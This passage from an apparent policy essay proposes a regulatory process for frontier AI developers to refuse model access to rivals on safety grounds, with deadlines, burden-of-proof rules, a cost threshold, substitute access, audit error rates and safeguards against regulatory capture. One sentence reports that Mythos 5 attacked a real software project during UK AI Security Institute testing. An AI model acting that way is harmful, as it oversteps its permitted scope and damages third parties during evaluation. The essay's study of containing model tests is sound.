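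Courts can be slow even with a committee to help them. Both sides have appealed, although Google did not ask to halt the preparatory work. In July, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs wanted the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the finding overturned. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

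Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also told the trial court that the plaintiffs' proposed measures go beyond the judgment. A year after the final judgment, the parties are still arguing about what it requires. A rival that waited that long for access to Fable 5 would have received an obsolete model.

### A design for a safety exemption

A safety exemption process for frontier AI has to be faster than the US search case and more independent than Android's certification. One way to save time is to assess rivals separately from models. An auditor can check in advance whether a rival can protect a model, because that depends on its staff, security and safeguards, which change slowly. Each new model has to be tested for danger, but one set of tests can serve every applicant.

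The process could work as follows:

1. A rival qualifies by passing an outside audit of its security and safeguards, which it repeats every year.
2. An independent body tests each frontier model for dangerous abilities, both with and without safeguards, before its general release. The mandatory tests that Dario Amodei has called for could serve this purpose.
3. When a qualified rival requests access, the incumbent has 14 days to grant it or file a refusal. The refusal must name the dangerous ability, give the evidence, explain why the rival's protections are inadequate, and offer the widest access the incumbent considers safe.
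4. The rival gets that narrower access immediately. The regulator then has 30 days to decide on the rest.
5. Either side can appeal to a court. The regulator's decision takes effect in the meantime, unless it orders the incumbent to hand over weights.

The whole process would take 44 days, about half the three months that Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model. These periods are suggestions, and a regulator might need longer for a new kind of biological risk than for a familiar cyber risk.

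If the incumbent offers an ability to its own customers, it should not be able to call the same ability too dangerous for a rival with equal safeguards. Part 68 of the US telephone rules follows this principle, since AT&T had to certify its own equipment too. The standard should also cover internal use. Anthropic could then refuse to help a careless developer build a frontier model, but it would have to identify the protections that developer lacked. If it argued that AI research in general was moving too fast, it would have to stop using the model for its own AI research, since that also adds to the pace.

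An access rule can't require identical treatment in every case, because an incumbent may have a secure building and 200 security staff while a rival has ten people and a rented office. A rival refused on these grounds should be able to learn exactly what it has to improve, and apply again.

Each side should bear the burden of proof on the facts it is best placed to know. The incumbent has the model's test results and records of misuse, so it should have to prove that access is dangerous. A rival should have to prove that its own servers are secure, but not that the model is safe, because it has never used the model.

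How much proof to require depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that granting access is dangerous, *H* the harm if the regulator wrongly grants it, and *C* the loss to competition if the regulator wrongly refuses. Refusing is better when the expected harm from granting access, *pH*, is greater than the expected loss from refusing, (1 − *p*)*C*. That is the case when

p > C / (C + H)

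Suppose *C* is 10 units and giving the weights to a dangerous recipient would cause harm *H* of 320 units. The regulator should refuse if the chance that the recipient is dangerous is above 3%. If the rival used an API instead, and the supplier could cut it off after an eighth of the harm, *H* would fall to 40 units and the threshold would rise to 20%. A 10% chance of danger would therefore justify refusing the weights but not the API. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, and for a possible catastrophe the regulator should use a pessimistic figure for *H*. But the calculation shows why an incumbent should need much stronger evidence to refuse an API than to withhold weights.

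**The least restrictive substitute.** A refusal should take away no more access than the danger requires. This table gives one possible set of substitutes.

| Access requested | What the rival gets if the danger is real | How long the refusal lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | API with filters on the dangerous subject | 3 months |
| API with research filters lifted | The same access with an outside reviewer monitoring it | 3 months |
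| Weights under licence | Fine-tuning on the incumbent's servers | 6 months |
| Public weights | API access, or compute to train a model | Until new tests support release |

Substitutes make refusal less attractive as a tactic, because the incumbent can't leave a rival with nothing. But a rival that gets an API instead of weights still depends on the incumbent, so the law would also need the notice and evidence rules suggested earlier for API cut-offs. The regulator should be able to restore access if the evidence is too weak. Google faces no comparable outside check when it suspends an Android assistant.

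A refusal to share on safety grounds should expire unless the incumbent proves the danger again, because the danger may have passed. Defenders may have fixed the relevant software flaws, or somebody else may have published an equally capable model. But a refusal to publish weights should not expire automatically, because an overworked regulator could then let a dangerous model be released just by missing a deadline.

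**Penalties.** The law could base the fine on what the incumbent earned during an unjustified delay, as the CREATES Act does for drug samples. It should fine incumbents for missed deadlines, concealed test results and hidden restrictions, but not for losing after filing honest evidence on time. Otherwise an incumbent with a real but uncertain concern might share the model to avoid the risk of a fine. Every restriction would also have to be visible to the customer, as Anthropic's limits on AI development now are, so that the customer could contest it.

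### Refusing a safe rival or admitting a dangerous one

No audit is perfectly accurate, and a stricter one admits fewer dangerous companies but rejects more safe ones. Suppose 100 companies apply, five of which would misuse the model or lose control of it, and the audit catches 80% of the dangerous companies and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones. It would admit one dangerous company and reject about ten safe ones. More than two-thirds of its rejections would be mistakes, because safe applicants are much more common.

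A stricter audit might catch 95% of the dangerous companies but wrongly reject 30% of the safe ones. The expected number of dangerous companies admitted would fall from 1 to 0.25, while the number of safe ones rejected would rise from about 10 to about 29. The stricter audit would be worse for access through an ordinary API, where the supplier can cut off a company that misbehaves, but probably better for access to weights.

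Appeals help safe companies but can also admit dangerous ones. If a second, equally accurate auditor independently re-examined every company the first had rejected, only about one safe company would remain excluded. But the second auditor would also clear about one of the four dangerous companies the first had caught, nearly doubling the number of dangerous companies admitted. A company that wins on appeal could therefore start with monitored API access and receive model weights only after a period without problems.

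The design handles reckless or badly protected rivals better than deceptive ones, such as a front company for a hostile state. It also can't correct a wrong decision to publish weights. Auditing recipients is irrelevant for published weights because everyone is a recipient, so the decision depends entirely on tests of the model. If those tests can't rule out a catastrophic ability, the regulator should refuse publication and order a substitute.

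### Scarce experts and regulatory capture

Arnao and colleagues list 12 fields in which the search committee needs expertise, from software engineering to contract law. An AI regulator would also need people who understand virology, cyberattacks and the training of frontier models. Few such people exist, and developers can pay them far more than a government can.

Testing each model once for all applicants would save a lot of expert time. The regulator could also borrow staff from bodies that already test frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and charge developers for the cost. It would need the kind of access to developers' staff and internal systems that the Microsoft committee had. It would also have to contain its tests, since Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK institute was testing it.

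The law should state what happens if the experts miss their deadline. For an API or structured access, the rival could then get what it asked for, since the regulator can still withdraw access. For weights, the substitute should continue until the regulator decides.

Outsiders could also help the regulator. Wolters Kluwer contrasts "police patrol" oversight, in which officials look for violations themselves, with "fire alarm" oversight, in which affected companies report them. Fire alarms need fewer officials but depend on public information. The Commission's draft would have required Google to provide public versions of all its progress reports on Android, but the final decision routinely requires this only for the last report on each feature. An AI regulator could publish each refusal and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would help an attacker, so that rivals and independent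 researchers could challenge weak claims.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent. The Commission's consultation on search data shows the pressure a large company can apply. According to PPC Land, the Commission found that Google contacted more than 60 outside parties, including academics and think tanks, and urged them to take part. At least 30 of them made submissions or contacted the Commission, and most expressed views similar to Google's. Google confirmed it had paid several respondents for participating. The Commission said it judged every submission on its merits.

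An AI regulator would be especially exposed to conflicts of interest, because many of the relevant experts work for the leading developers, receive research money from them or hope to be hired by them. It could require everyone who submits evidence to disclose such ties, assign testers to models at random, and bar its senior staff for a year or two from joining a developer they had regulated. A long bar would reduce the conflict of interest but make it even harder to recruit experts.

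Rivals can also capture a regulator by persuading it to dismiss real dangers, and politicians can capture one too. The US government's export order of June 2026 cited national security without giving details, and a safety exemption that allowed secret reasons would invite the same problem. Some evidence about weapons has to stay secret, but a judge with security clearance could examine it and publish at least the outcome, the type of danger and the date the refusal expires.
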